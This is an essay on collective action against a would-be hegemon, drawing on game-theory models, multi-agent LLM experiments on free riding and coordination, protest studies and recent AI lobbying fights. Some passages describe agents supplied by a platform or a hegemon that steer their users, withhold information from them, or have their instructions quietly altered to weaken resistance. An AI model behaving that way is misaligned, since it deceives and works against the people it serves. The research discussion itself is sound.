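Large groups also have trouble finding out what their members want. Suppose protection costs $40 a head for a million people, half of whom value it at $100 and half at $20. It is worth $60 on average, so they should buy it. But only the members know their own values, and nobody has to pay more than they say the protection is worth to them. Someone who falsely claims the lower value might stop the project in a group of two, but makes almost no difference in a group of a million. Nearly everyone therefore claims $20, and the group raises half of what it needs.

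George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that people's incentive to hide how much they value a project defeats every possible voluntary scheme for funding it as the group grows, provided that the project would not be worth its cost if everyone placed the lowest possible value on it. A better agent doesn't solve this problem, because even if it knows exactly what protection is worth to its owner, the owner wants it to keep that quiet. Shahidi and colleagues likewise expect that agents may withhold information to get their owners a better price.

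Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, study groups that need a certain number of people to act, as a boycott or a protest does. Success is worth the same to every member, but acting is a greater burden for some than for others, and each member knows only their own burden. As the group's size, *n*, grows, voluntary action becomes certain to succeed if the number who must act, *m*, grows more slowly than *n*^(2/3), and certain to fail if *m* grows faster.

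The two-thirds exponent can be derived roughly as follows. A member acts only if their cost is lower than the value of success times their chance of being pivotal. When about *m* people, the number needed, are expected to act, that chance is roughly 1/√*m*. If costs are evenly spread from zero upwards, the fraction of members whose costs are low enough is also about 1/√*m*, so about *n*/√*m* of the *n* members act. That is enough only if *n*/√*m* is at least *m*, which means *m* can be at most about *n*^(2/3).

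So if a group becomes eight times as large, the number of people it needs can safely grow only fourfold. A movement that must mobilise a fixed 3.5% of the population needs eight times as many people. By this reasoning, it will do worse in a large country than in a small one, unless enough people would act whether or not their help mattered.

### Calling for volunteers

Organisation helps, up to a point, when a group is too large to succeed without it. In what Battaglini and Palfrey call a *volunteer-based organisation*, members first say privately whether they are willing to act. If there are too few volunteers, the organiser calls off the plan and nobody has to give anything up. If there are more than enough, the organiser randomly picks exactly as many as the plan needs. Those picked have good reason to act, because they know the plan will fail without them.

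AI agents could run such a scheme very cheaply. The table shows how well it might work when success is worth 0.8 to each member and members' costs of acting are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that four in five would rather act than see the group fail. The result for 10,000 members is from Battaglini and Palfrey, and the other chances are rough calculations from their formula.

| Members | Volunteers needed | Share of the group | Chance of success |
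|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71 | 7% | Just over half |
| 10,000 | 502 | 5% | More than 20% |
| 100,000 | 3,557 | 3.6% | Under 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 25,179 | 2.5% | A few in a million |

Without an organisation, the chance would be zero in every row. Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents is therefore about the size at which cheap agents could make a real difference, though on these assumptions it would still fail more than half the time. For a million holders, the scheme is nearly useless. Battaglini and Palfrey conclude that voluntary organisations can serve groups of thousands, but that societies of tens of millions need institutions with the power to compel people.

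AI could also lead more groups to organise. In another part of the model, members set up an organisation only if it is worth its running cost, so groups above a certain size don't set one up. Agents that cut the running cost would raise that size limit.

Agents could also show everyone a live count of the members who have joined, so that people could wait until success looks likely. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) models this kind of waiting. Early joiners encourage others, but a slow start discourages them, and the movement can stall for good. Letting members wait does not change the two-thirds limit. In very large groups, the movement either succeeds immediately or never does.

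### When the limit doesn't apply

The outlook is much better if every member values success more than the greatest sacrifice anyone could have to make. The organiser can then pick people at random, and all of them will agree to act because the plan depends on each of them. In Battaglini and Palfrey's model, this works for a group of any size. The condition might hold for resistance to permanent domination if the organiser asked people to give up only things like money or a subscription, but few people would consider prison a comparable sacrifice.

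The scheme also relies on calling exactly as many people as the task needs. A sensible organiser would call some extra people in case some didn't turn up. But then no single person's help is needed if everyone else turns up, and anyone who suspects this will happen has a reason to stay at home.

Splitting a task into smaller pieces can make success worth what each person has to give up. Someone who won't give a whole day may give an hour. AI holders could divide some kinds of resistance very finely, for instance by each lending a few minutes of computing time to search a would-be hegemon's software for flaws, but they can't divide up the risk that one whistleblower takes.

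Finally, some people are glad to act whatever others do. If their share of the population exceeds the share the task requires, the task will succeed. An agent that could find the most committed 4% might be more useful than one that tried to persuade the rest.

### Would you let an agent bind you?

Battaglini and Palfrey give an example of what an enforceable promise could add. Ten neighbours want to hold an event that is worth 0.5 to each of them. Three of them must give up an afternoon, which is worth as much as 1 to some of them. If they draw lots, even the busiest neighbour has only a 30% chance of losing an afternoon worth 1, an expected loss of 0.3, so before the draw all ten prefer it to having no event. But a busy neighbour who is picked will refuse, since the afternoon is worth more to them than the event.

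An agent with authority over its owner's money or computing power could prevent this. The owner would agree to the draw in advance, and the agent would contribute even if the owner later changed their mind. In the model, groups that can enforce such promises do far better. They succeed every time, whatever their size, if the share of members who must act is small enough compared with the value of success.

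Each owner must still decide whether to grant the agent that authority. The ten neighbours prefer the draw to no event, but each would prefer that the other nine held the draw without them. The busiest would then gain 0.5 instead of 0.2. So agents that can bind their owners would make people keep their promises without giving them a reason to make any. An owner might still agree if the others' promises depended on their own, or if members received some private benefit such as cheaper insurance. A narrow authority would be easier to accept than a broad one. Many people might let an agent spend up to $10 on one named defence, but not let it decide when they go on strike.

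Binding promises could be even more useful to a would-be hegemon. In the example of the million holders, $10 buys a holder only a tenth of a cent of protection, so a self-interested holder would accept one cent for a binding promise not to resist. The would-be hegemon could then buy off all million holders for $10,000, although together they have $1 billion at stake. Today it would struggle to reach so many people or enforce their promises, but AI agents could make both easy. Courts could refuse to enforce such contracts, if they were still independent.

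### Who makes everyone keep their word?

Krier doesn't expect agents to replace the state. If a delivery company's agent agrees to pay residents for using their street and the company then refuses to pay, a court has to make it. He also accepts that nobody can bargain with someone who intends to release a deadly pathogen, and that the state must stop them by force.

The economist Daron Acemoglu has argued that people with political power can't make a believable promise not to abuse it later, because nobody above them can enforce it. Krier's most important concession is to agree that "the sovereign can always renege". He hopes that public records of agents' deals would make theft and bribery more politically damaging, and that automated audits would catch corruption early.

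Those safeguards might restrain a minister who fears losing an election, but they are much weaker against someone seeking lasting control, who would also try to take over the courts and auditors. Software can hold a deposit and pay it out when somebody breaks a promise, but no deposit would deter a person who expected to own everything afterwards. Agents could therefore help holders make and enforce deals while the law still worked, but would be least dependable after a seizure of power.

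Members also need to know whom they are dealing with. Shahidi and colleagues warn of *Sybil attacks*, in which one person pretends to be many. A would-be hegemon could sign up thousands of false volunteers, and the plan would fail when the organiser called on some of them and they did nothing. The group could demand proof of identity, but the records would be as dangerous to members as a donor list. Some cryptographic methods might let an agent prove that it acts for a real person without revealing which one, but they would work only if a great many people adopted them.

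It also matters whether an agent serves its user or its provider. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring to a platform from agents that the platform provides. The platform's agent is easier to use but may steer its user towards choices that benefit the platform. If a holder's agent came from the would-be hegemon, it might never tell the holder about the coalition.

Appeals can even become less effective when communication is easy. Job applicants can now produce a tailored letter in seconds, so employers receive far more of them and find it harder to pick out the right candidate. If launching a campaign takes no money or effort, AI holders may receive thousands of appeals a day, most of them trivial or fake. Their agents would have to decide which few deserved attention.

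### Cheaper to join, cheaper to buy

AI also changes the effort and resources resistance requires from each side, and models of contests between groups give a rough idea of the effect. None of these models includes AI, so what follows is inference.

AI agents should reduce the fixed cost of taking part, which Pecorino and Temimi added to the standard model. A holder's agent can read an appeal, check it and send the money without involving its owner. This should help large groups most. In the earlier contest, where a million holders with $1,000 each at stake faced one actor with $1 billion at stake, a ten-cent cost of joining cut the holders' chance of winning from 50% to 0.5%.

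But AI also lets people buy effort at a steady price, since the tenth hour of an AI agent's work costs the same as the first. The holders had a good chance in that contest only because the actor's costs rose steeply, and they won't have one if the actor can rent more agents. The table assumes that joining is free and that both sides face the same kind of costs.

| What doubling one's effort does to its marginal cost | Holders' chance with $1,000 each at stake | Holders' chance with $1 million each at stake |
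|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 50% | 97% |
| Raises it by 41% | 1% | 50% |
| Raises it by 23% | 0.06% | 11% |
| Nothing | About one in a million | 0.1% |

If each holder has $1,000 at stake, AI removes the ten-cent cost of joining, and marginal cost still rises by 41%, the holders end up slightly better off because their chance goes from 0.5% to 1%. If marginal cost rises by only 23%, they end up worse off than before they had agents.

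People who pay more might also get better agents. Krier expects the quality gap to be small and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anybody else's. Shahidi and colleagues agree that software is cheap to copy, but note that an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power it uses, so its price could rise with the stakes. They expect the benefit of extra computing power to shrink eventually, which would limit the advantage of those who pay more.

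A would-be hegemon can rent a million agents to write letters, but genuine votes, first-hand testimony and crowds of real people will stay hard to buy in bulk. Holders should therefore have a better chance where the outcome depends on these than where it depends on who can pay for more computing.

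## Do AI agents contribute or free-ride when each serves its own owner?

AI agents can make it almost free to join a defence, but somebody still has to pay for the defence itself. In the earlier example of a million holders, an agent that seeks only its owner's gain will keep its owner's $10, and if all million agents do the same, the defence will go unfunded. An agent that pays anyway helps everyone else at its owner's expense, so the owner may replace it with one that keeps the money.

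Developers could build in a rule that makes agents contribute, but *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves that a rule that changes what an agent does for its owner must either reward the owner for lying or put the owner's best outcome out of reach. Suppose keeping the $10 would be best for the owner, but the rule makes the agent contribute it. If the agent would still keep the money for an owner who claimed to be broke, the owner gains by lying. If it would contribute no matter what the owner said, the owner can't get the result they wanted.

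The conflict disappears when owners want to contribute, because an obedient agent will then contribute for them. But delegation could still reduce contributions. Many players in Weimann and colleagues' large groups gave something when they decided in person, but people like them might tell an agent to save them money.

### Selfish and collective instructions

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated users who could choose between selfish and cooperative agents. They used three games of 20 rounds. In each round, each agent received only the number of other agents that had cooperated in the previous round.

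- **Public goods game.** Each agent keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and shares them equally among the group.
- **Collective risk game.** If at least half of the agents give up one unit each, every agent receives two units, including those that gave nothing.
- **Common resource game.** Agents harvest something that regrows, such as a forest. A greedy agent takes twice as much as a restrained one, but if all are greedy in the first round, nothing is left.

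The researchers asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. Some prompts asked for a selfish strategy, using words such as "self-interested", and others for a collective one, using words such as "altruistic". Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each game. The researchers tested the public goods strategies against every possible history of a short four-player game. Depending on the model, the collective strategies cooperated 39–68% of the time and the selfish ones 8–14%.

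The simulation had 512 users, each with one of the models and one of the two instructions. Their agents played in random groups of 4 or, in a separate experiment, 64. After four games, each user looked at one other user's results and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction the better that user had done. A few users also changed model or instruction at random. The table shows averages from the end of 100 runs, each lasting 2,000 generations. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from 0% (the lowest possible) to 100% (the highest).

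| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish instructions came to dominate all three games. The 23% score in the collective risk game is close to the roughly 24% that a group of 64 scores when nobody contributes. The agents were free-riding, roughly as their users asked, and users moved to selfish instructions because those brought higher payoffs.

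### Why did cooperation last longer in groups of four?

Willis and colleagues think the likely reason is that some groups of four consisted entirely of collective agents and did far better than the rest. To illustrate this with a simplified version of the public goods game, suppose half of the users have agents that contribute in the first round, and afterwards only if all three other agents contributed in the previous round. The other half have agents that never contribute.

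In a group of four conditional contributors, each member earns 40 units over 20 rounds. If a free rider replaces one of them, the other three stop contributing after the first round. The free rider then earns 21.5 units and the others earn 20.5 each. Free riders earn more than conditional contributors in every mixed group. But across all groups, conditional contributors average 22.6 units and free riders 20.8, so users have a reason to copy the contributors.

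In a group of 64, the same rule works only if all 63 others follow it. Even if 90% of users had conditional contributors, one of these agents would be in such a group in only about 0.13% of games, compared with 73% in a group of four. A more forgiving rule would survive a few free riders, but they would still benefit. This is close to Olson's point that one member of a large group can stop contributing without changing what the others do.

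Collective agents fared worse in the collective risk game because they often contributed more than the group needed. A selfish agent could then contribute less without endangering the benefit, and earned more by doing so.

The groups of 4 and 64 differ in the return on giving as well as in size. In the public goods game, an agent gets back half a unit for each unit it gives in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. The lower return could explain much of the difference between their results, as it did in Isaac and Walker's experiments with people. The million holders get back even less, so the result for 64 is more relevant to them.

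Another experiment seems at first to suggest the opposite. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a collective risk game in which six agents had 40 units each. If the group contributed less than 120 units over ten rounds, its members risked losing everything they had kept. The researchers then simulated a population in which agents copied whichever models earned more.

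When the population was a single group of six, the most successful model was Qwen3-235B, which usually skipped its last payment. An agent that pays less than the rest of its group always earns more than their average. When 30 agents played in random groups of six, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best if the risk of loss was 50% or 90%. It paid exactly its fair share, so all-Gemini groups met the target, while all-Qwen groups usually missed it. The number of agents sharing the collective good was always six, so this result doesn't contradict Willis and colleagues. It suggests that cooperative agents can spread if users compare results across many small groups.

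### Do agents free-ride without being told to?

The agents in Huynh and colleagues' experiment were often generous when given no goal. Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk of loss, which cost their owners money and helped nobody. Adding a statement that only the player's own cash payoff mattered cut Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution at zero risk from 18 units to 0.3, but Grok 4.20 still gave about 37 of its 40 units.

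Even with that statement, Claude and Gemini paid their full share when the risk was only 10%. An owner would have kept 36 units on average, instead of 20, if nobody in the group had contributed. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave much less at low risk than at high risk. This apparent cooperation may therefore be a habit of splitting costs equally. The habit also seems easy to switch off, so a would-be hegemon that supplied other people's agents might weaken resistance by adding a sentence to their instructions.

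Early evidence suggested that models trained to reason step by step were more likely to free-ride. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play a public goods game in which they could join an institution that let members reward or punish each other. Llama-3.3-70B, which was not a reasoning model, gave 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4 on average, and a quarter or less 69% of the time. But reasoning didn't always lead to free riding, since two versions of another reasoning model, o3-mini, rarely or never gave that little.

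Later results make reasoning look less important. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points. All the newer models consistently failed to cooperate in one-off games, with or without reasoning, although contracts between agents recovered about 80% of the possible gain. The older GPT-4o free-rode about 80% of the time in their public goods game, but never in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, which gave agents no goal. The games differed in other ways too, but the contrast fits the view that instructions matter a great deal.

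Some agents withhold contributions to protect themselves. In an investment game in *CollabSim* (2026), agents in larger groups tended to settle on private investment so that others couldn't exploit them. The collective good is then just as underfunded as if they had withheld out of greed.

### When agents get in each other's way

Both free riding and coordination failure can lead to bad outcomes for a group. An agent that free-rides gains by holding back, so its owner has no reason to want it to change. But in a coordination failure, an owner could do better if their agent alone acted differently.

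*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a coordination failure among fifty agents running GPT-5.4 Mini. The agents repeatedly chose between two identical roads, each of which slowed as more agents used it. An even split would have given everyone a 60-minute journey. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, journeys averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers were expected to switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other one, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

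With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the busier road that switched alone would have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26. The agents were therefore failing their own owners as well as the group. They apparently all expected the others to switch, and because they ran the same model, they all stayed put for 100 rounds.

People given the same warning did much better, averaging about 62 minutes. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. A would-be hegemon might likewise learn to exploit opponents whose agents all react the same way.

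The same three researchers found a different kind of waste in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). Sixteen agents each had one job to finish on either of two servers. The larger server broke down and recovered, but an out-of-date report still listed it as unavailable. In a controlled test, no agent tried it at first. After the researchers explained that the server might recover and labelled the report more clearly, 99% of Claude Haiku 5.5's choices went to it. Those agents had evidently avoided the server because they lacked information, rather than because they were free riding by waiting for another agent to show that it worked.

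Sharing the news of a success created another problem. With nine jobs left, the larger server could finish six and the smaller one two. Four of the five models sent nearly everything to the larger server, so about six jobs got done and the smaller server stood idle. If one agent alone had switched to the smaller server, it would have been certain to finish its job, instead of having a two-in-three chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake and sent too many jobs to the smaller server.

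Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average from 6 jobs to 7.25, while giving the whole group the same number lowered it to about 5. Different numbers also helped Gemini, but made little or no difference to Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Holders could do something similar if their agents were all searching the same part of a would-be hegemon's software for flaws.

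Other experiments found coordination problems. In Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven agents running very small models competed for a limited resource. Giving the agents different models and the ability to learn made overloads more common when there was room for fewer than half of them, but rarer when there was plenty of room. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that larger groups did worse at a guessing game in which players got feedback only on the group's combined result. The decline was often steeper for AI agents than for people, because the agents kept changing their guesses even when the group was close to the answer.

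Qwen's missed payments in the collective risk game resemble free riding but were at least partly a mistake. It skipped the last payment as often when the group needed the money as when it didn't. When the risk of loss was high, skipping a needed payment hurt its own owner too. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed their target, but replacing one of them with a Qwen agent made the group miss it in 19 of 30 games.

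### What happens when people delegate?

In all these experiments, researchers wrote the agents' instructions, but real owners will choose their own. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), people chose or programmed agents to play for them in a game with a 90% risk of loss. Groups that delegated succeeded more often. But *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such research, notes that the gains were very unequal and that most participants said afterwards they would rather play themselves.

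*Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that in negotiations among several people, many were similarly reluctant to let an AI negotiate for them, partly because they wanted to make their own decisions. Those who did seemed to gain slightly, and the people they dealt with gained as much or more. Using a good agent can thus be a small collective good, and people may use such agents too little.

### From games to a hegemon

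None of these games had an opponent trying to defeat the group, and the agents played for points or small sums. But higher stakes wouldn't necessarily change a faithful agent's choice. If each of the million holders had $1 million to lose, a holder's $10 contribution would still buy that holder only $1 worth of protection, so an agent that counted only its owner's gain would keep the money.

In Willis and colleagues' simulation, selfish instructions spread as users copied each other for 2,000 generations. That fits ordinary life better than a struggle for power, because people who lose to a hegemon don't get another chance. The danger may arise before such a struggle, if owners choose agents for how much money they save on everyday purchases and then rely on the same agents when a threat appears.

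The simulation also left out brand loyalty, and its agents couldn't talk to each other or make enforceable agreements. Cooperation might have survived if owners had kept their original instructions. In the public goods game, groups of Claude or GPT agents did well until the share with collective instructions fell to around 40%. So a large minority of owners who sincerely want to resist might be enough to sustain cooperation, provided they don't change their agents' instructions when they see free riders doing better.

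Willis and colleagues tested small, cheap models and limited how much they reasoned. Some other experiments included newer models. Huynh and colleagues included GPT-5.6 Luna, and the server experiment included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but it tested coordination rather than free riding. None of these studies included the strongest public models of December 2026.

More capable agents might coordinate better, but the evidence so far is mixed. GPT-5.4 Mini no longer got stuck on one road when reasoning was switched on. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck in all ten runs, including the five without the warning. Greater capability is even less likely to stop free riding, because an agent that better understands its owner's financial interests will be less likely to pay by mistake.

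## Have cheaper tools helped the dispersed side so far?

AI agents that organise people for almost nothing would continue a long trend. Mobile phones and social networks have already made it much easier to find allies and arrange a meeting, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

When Olson published his book in 1965, reaching a thousand strangers meant printing leaflets, paying for postage or knocking on doors. Lupia and Sin (2003) argue in *Which Public Goods are Endangered?* that some of his conclusions depend on the communication technology of his time. If a message to a thousand people costs no more than a message to ten, a large group's organising cost needn't be much higher than a small one's. Members can also see more easily who has contributed, for example on a public list of donors.

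Easier communication doesn't raise anyone's share of the benefit, so it should help most when people want to act but can't find each other. It should help least when they have found each other but would still rather leave the work to others.

### Phones in Africa

Mobile phones reached much of Africa before landlines did, so their arrival was a large and sudden change. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Manacorda and Tesei compared phone coverage with reports of protests across the continent from 1998 to 2012. Phone companies build masts in cities first, and cities have more protests anyway, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They therefore used lightning, which damages phone equipment and slows the spread of coverage. Areas with more lightning got phones later for reasons unrelated to politics, and lightning didn't predict protests in the years before phones arrived.

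Manacorda and Tesei found that mobile phone coverage increased protest only when the economy was doing badly. When growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per head rose by 8–23% more in an area with full coverage than in an area with none, depending on which record of protests they used. The effect was stronger in cities, in undemocratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media. Survey data suggest that about half of the effect came from better information and half from easier coordination.

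So phones seem to have helped people act on a grievance they already had. AI agents might work the same way, making little difference while a would-be hegemon seems harmless and more of a difference once people are angry. But the phones were basic ones for calls and texts, and the data end before most Africans had mobile internet.

### A social network in Russia

In December 2011, Russians in many cities protested against fraud in the parliamentary elections. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, studied whether VK, the country's most popular social network, had helped the protests. Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and most of its first users were students there. They brought in friends and relatives from home, so VK spread faster in cities that happened to have sent many students to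 the university in Durov's time. The economists compared these cities with ones that had sent students a few years earlier or later.

They estimated that 10% more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK doesn't seem to have done this by turning people against the government. Cities with more users gave the ruling party more votes, and weeks before the election their residents had been less likely to say they were ready to protest.

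The evidence points to easier coordination instead. The effect was larger in big cities, where arranging a protest is harder. Protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud on both. VK also made no difference until it had enough users in a city. If the same holds for AI agents, they may do little to help a large group coordinate when they are split between rival platforms and can't communicate with each other.

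Enikolopov and colleagues (2023) later reported in an *Online Corrigendum* that 58 of the study's 625 cities had the wrong coordinates. With the right ones, cities' distances from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg were almost perfectly correlated, and including both in the analysis made the link between Durov's fellow students and VK use too weak to support any conclusion. When they used driving distances instead, the link returned, and the estimates were only slightly lower than before, at about 4.3 percentage points and 18%.

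They give sensible reasons for this change, and using only one of the two original distances also restores the result. But they chose the new method after seeing the old one fail. The estimate is also imprecise, since the true effect on the chance of a protest could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 11.6 percentage points.

In a 2023 summary of their work, Enikolopov and colleagues also warn that the protests took the Russian government by surprise. A government that expects protesters to use social media can censor their plans or flood the network with its own messages.

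### More campaigns, fewer victories

Mass movements have become more common as cheaper communication has spread, but they have succeeded less often. If cheaper communication helped large groups overall, their success rate should have risen. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) counts 96 nonviolent campaigns to remove a national leader or win independence that began in 2010–19, compared with 60 in the decade before. But fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns have succeeded since 2010. The rate had stayed above 40% since the 1960s and reached 65% in the 1990s.

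The Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard, where Chenoweth works, gives a much bleaker figure, writing that mass movements demanding democracy have failed in about 90% of cases since 2010. The difference probably reflects a narrower set of movements, because many campaigns against a leader are mainly about prices, corruption or independence. It may also reflect failures since 2020. Both figures show the same direction of change, but its size is very uncertain.

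Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements than on the possibility that governments have become better at repression. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Recent movements also rely heavily on street demonstrations, which are easy to call online, and neglect strikes and other methods that take more preparation. More than half of recent movements had a violent fringe, up from about a third. A violent fringe tends to put off supporters and give the government an excuse for a crackdown.

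Digital organising could explain some of this. People who can fill a square within days may never build the committees, strike funds and trusted leaders they need for a long struggle. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that a big march used to prove that its organisers had these things, because nobody could arrange one without them. A government that sees an equally large crowd today can't draw the same conclusion.

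Chenoweth and Cebul (2026), in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, find similar strengths and weaknesses in the youth protests of 2024 and 2025. Leaderless movements can gather quickly and are hard to suppress completely. But they struggle to restrain violent members or make promises the other side will believe, which weakens them in negotiations. In Nepal, activists brought down the government and then chose an interim one on the chat platform Discord. In Madagascar, protests against the president ended in a military coup. AI agents might supply some of the discipline these movements lack, if people were willing to let the agents bind them to agreements.

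There are two reasons not to blame technology for the whole decline. First, *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, which describes a dataset covering 1945 to 2013, dates the fall in success from 2001, before social networks were widely used. Second, when starting a campaign becomes easier, people will start more campaigns with little chance of winning, which lowers the success rate even if no campaign has become weaker. If 34% of the 96 recent campaigns succeeded, that would be about 33 victories, and the 60 campaigns of the previous decade would have needed a 55% success rate to produce as many.

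The people who run such movements also see problems that better communication won't solve. In 2025 the Nonviolent Action Lab gathered 36 activists, scholars and donors from 21 countries and asked them why autocrats survive. According to the Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization*, their most urgent concern was that opponents of autocracy are divided, while autocratic governments have money and help each other.

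### When do dispersed interests win?

Democracies offer gentler tests of whether a dispersed public can beat a concentrated interest. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out in the 1970s that it sometimes does. Despite opposition from a few large industries, Congress had just passed a series of laws on car safety, pollution and consumer protection that spread small benefits over everyone else. Olson's theory alone would not predict that such laws would pass.

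Wilson sorted policies by who gains and who pays.

| | A few gain | Many gain |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as when unions face employers | Entrepreneurial politics: a small group pays to protect the public, as with pollution rules |
| **Many pay** | Client politics: a small group gets a quiet favour, as with sugar | Majoritarian politics: nearly everyone pays and nearly everyone gains, as with state pensions |

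In entrepreneurial politics, the industry has a strong reason to fight and the public has little reason to organise. Wilson thought the public could still win if a skilled campaigner acted on its behalf, usually by exposing a scandal or using a crisis. Ralph Nader did this for car safety with a book about dangerous cars, published in 1965. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and the company's president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. Congress passed a car safety law within months. Millions of drivers benefited, although very few of them had taken part in the campaign.

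This can get around free riding, but not reliably. It needs a campaigner, reporters who will listen and legislators who want the credit, and public attention may move on before anyone has enforced the new law.

### Four fights over AI

Recent disputes over AI in the United States fit different parts of Wilson's scheme.

| Dispute | Who organised against the companies | What it cost them | Result |
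|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | State officials, child-safety groups and the music industry | Mainly the time of people already paid to do such work | The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 |
| New data centres | Local residents | Evenings, legal fees and sometimes lost tax revenue for the area | Many projects delayed or cancelled, some moved elsewhere |
| Boycott of ChatGPT, 2026 | Online activists | A subscription, which users could replace with a rival's | OpenAI amended a military contract but kept it |
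| Federal AI bills, 2026 | A few members of Congress and advocacy groups | Staff time, and the risk of hostile election spending | No law by early December |

**The ban on state laws** began as client politics. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The AI companies that wanted the ban stood to gain much, while the public would have lost protections that most people had never heard of. Such favours can easily survive in a huge bill. The same bill raised the support price for sugar, and that provision became law.

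The ban failed because it also took power away from state officials. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a weaker version, then led the move to delete the ban altogether. The public mostly didn't have to organise, because these officials already had staff and their own reasons to object.

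The victory was not final, because in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A concentrated interest can keep making new proposals, and its opponents have to organize again each time.

**Opponents of data centres** have probably won more often than any other critics of AI. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes, found 142 local groups in 24 states and estimated that by early 2025 they had helped block or delay projects worth $64 billion. It counted another $98 billion in blocked or delayed projects over the next three months. Online tools helped, since residents could set up a Facebook group in minutes and copy arguments from the next county.

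But unlike a million scattered AI holders, a few hundred neighbours who fear for their water, electricity bills and quiet evenings each have a lot at stake, and they can meet in one room. Their success therefore fits Olson's theory quite well. A local win also protects only one place. After the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre in August 2025, the developer carried on with plans to build it outside the city's control.

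**The boycott** comes closest of these cases to action by a dispersed group. A campaign called QuitGPT asked people to cancel ChatGPT early in 2026, after OpenAI's president gave $25 million to a group supporting Trump. It grew sharply at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after Anthropic refused to drop limits on military use. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on one day as on the day before. Within days, OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans to the contract.

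Quitting was easy because it took seconds and a good substitute was available. Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, so Anthropic had a strong private interest in the boycott's success. A boycott against a would-be hegemon that had already absorbed or outclassed its competitors would have neither a good substitute nor a rival with such an interest.

The federal bills are an example of entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of AI developers would bear most of the cost of rules that protect everybody. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, describes three main proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Public worry about AI had grown since the summer, partly because of resignations at the leading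 companies. The bills therefore had the kind of crisis that Wilson thought such bills would need, but they still had to get past companies with a lot to lose.

### What did the money buy in November 2026?

AI companies' main legal ways to influence Congress are lobbying and election spending through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. In 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each.

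The largest AI network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Leading the Future's rival, Public First, supports candidates who favour regulation.

The main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI bill and was running for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, citing figures Sledge (2026) compiled for *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* in The Intercept. The networks spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Bores, who lost in June.

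One defeat can influence many people who weren't in the race. A legislator in another state who is considering an AI bill now knows that it could bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising. This threat is a cheap selective incentive, because the industry needs to punish only a few people. But the attacks can also draw attention to the cause, and Bores told The Intercept that this had happened in his race.

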